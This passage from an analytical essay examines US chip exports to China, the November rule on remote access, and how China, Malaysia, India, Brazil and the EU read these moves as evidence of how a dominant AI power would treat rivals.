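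All of these interpretations assume that a government has one intention. The BIS announcement attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. The Commerce Department had wanted to sell more. Guo Shan, a Chinese economist, told CNA that Beijing sees an internal fight in the United States and doesn't know whom to talk to. If policy depends on which officials currently prevail, it is weak evidence of what a later government would do with dominance.

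### What the exports might mean

American officials defended selling the H200 to China as good for American technology, although the sale could look like a step towards sharing. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, said it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was blunter about the weaker H20 in July 2025. He said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and that it was not selling even its third-best chips.

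The Chinese government behaved as if it believed him. Later that month it summoned Nvidia to say whether the H20 contained a way to track chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia said it did not. Beijing's later limits on the H200 also suggest it would accept slower progress to depend less on an American supplier. Nvidia has since developed software to detect diverted chips, which may be sensible but won't calm these fears.

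Trump has given another reason for selling chips to China. If the United States doesn't, he said in remarks quoted in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), "they'll make them themselves". A leading power with this motive will keep selling while its rival has an alternative and may stop once the rival has none, so these sales don't show how it would act after achieving dominance.

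Money and influence at home may also explain some decisions. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat in Congress, alleges that the administration asked Nvidia for a donation to the White House ballroom, and that approval for the H200 came within a couple of months of the company's $25 million gift, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). The timing doesn't prove a connection, and Nvidia had lobbied for such sales for months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. If the exports resulted from lobbying, Beijing can learn almost nothing from them about American intentions towards China.

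### How other governments read them

China objected angrily to the November rule but did not immediately retaliate. Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only to 27 January 2027, which lets Beijing reconsider soon. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese trade researcher calls the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's general licensing requirements remain, as does its ban on exports for American military use.

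Governments in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier have mostly asked for access and avoided taking sides. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. That July, Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the BRICS summit that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. Neither statement was only about the United States, and Lula's could equally apply to a dominant China.

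Malaysia has tried to satisfy both powers. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. In July the government began to require permits for exporting American AI chips and said it firmly opposed attempts to evade export controls. The United States included Malaysia in the November 2026 rule anyway. A country that cooperates in the hope of better treatment may conclude that cooperation brings little benefit, although American officials could reply that the permits had not stopped the diversion of chips.

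Even allies objected to the Diffusion Rule's tiers. On the day of its release, two European commissioners said they were concerned about its limits on some members of the European Union and argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration gave much the same reason for dropping the rule, so the complaint probably had some effect, which suggests that a leader listens to its customers while it still needs them.

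### Before and after dominance

Before a leader becomes dominant, a laggard can learn less from the leader's good conduct than from its bad conduct, because the leader may keep its word only while it needs the other side. For example, even a selfish American government will find it worthwhile to keep the truce while the United States needs Chinese minerals. If it breaks a promise during that time, China should expect worse once the United States no longer needs the minerals.

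The November rule is an awkward test of this because the understanding it may have broken was tacit. Beijing says that Washington broke it, but American officials had already complained that rare-earth magnets weren't arriving at the agreed volume and pace. Each government can therefore blame the other, and will if it is suspicious. Trump also said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months. That may be optimistic, but if he is right, China will soon be able to see how Washington behaves when it doesn't depend on China for rare earths.

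A leading power's treatment of countries that have no leverage over it today is a better guide to how it would behave once dominant. The United States closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and cancelled most of the agency's programmes, including many that provided medicine. The savings were tiny compared with the US economy. Poor countries had no way to make the United States continue the aid, so their position was closer than China's is now to that of a rival under a dominant power. The comparison is inexact because the aid was never payment for giving something up, and another president might restore it. Still, the cuts count against the hope that abundance alone would lead a dominant power to keep sharing the benefits.

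Even strong evidence of good intentions would lose much of its value over time. Suppose the leader gives its rival an unrestricted copy of its best model, and the rival becomes 91% sure that the leader intends to share. If the leader's intentions have a 5% chance of changing for the worse each year, as assumed earlier, the rival would be only 54% sure after ten years that the leader still intends to share. The 46% chance of betrayal is more than the 40% that the laggard in the earlier example could tolerate. On the same assumptions, a rival that had seen only sales of older chips would be about 33% sure after ten years.
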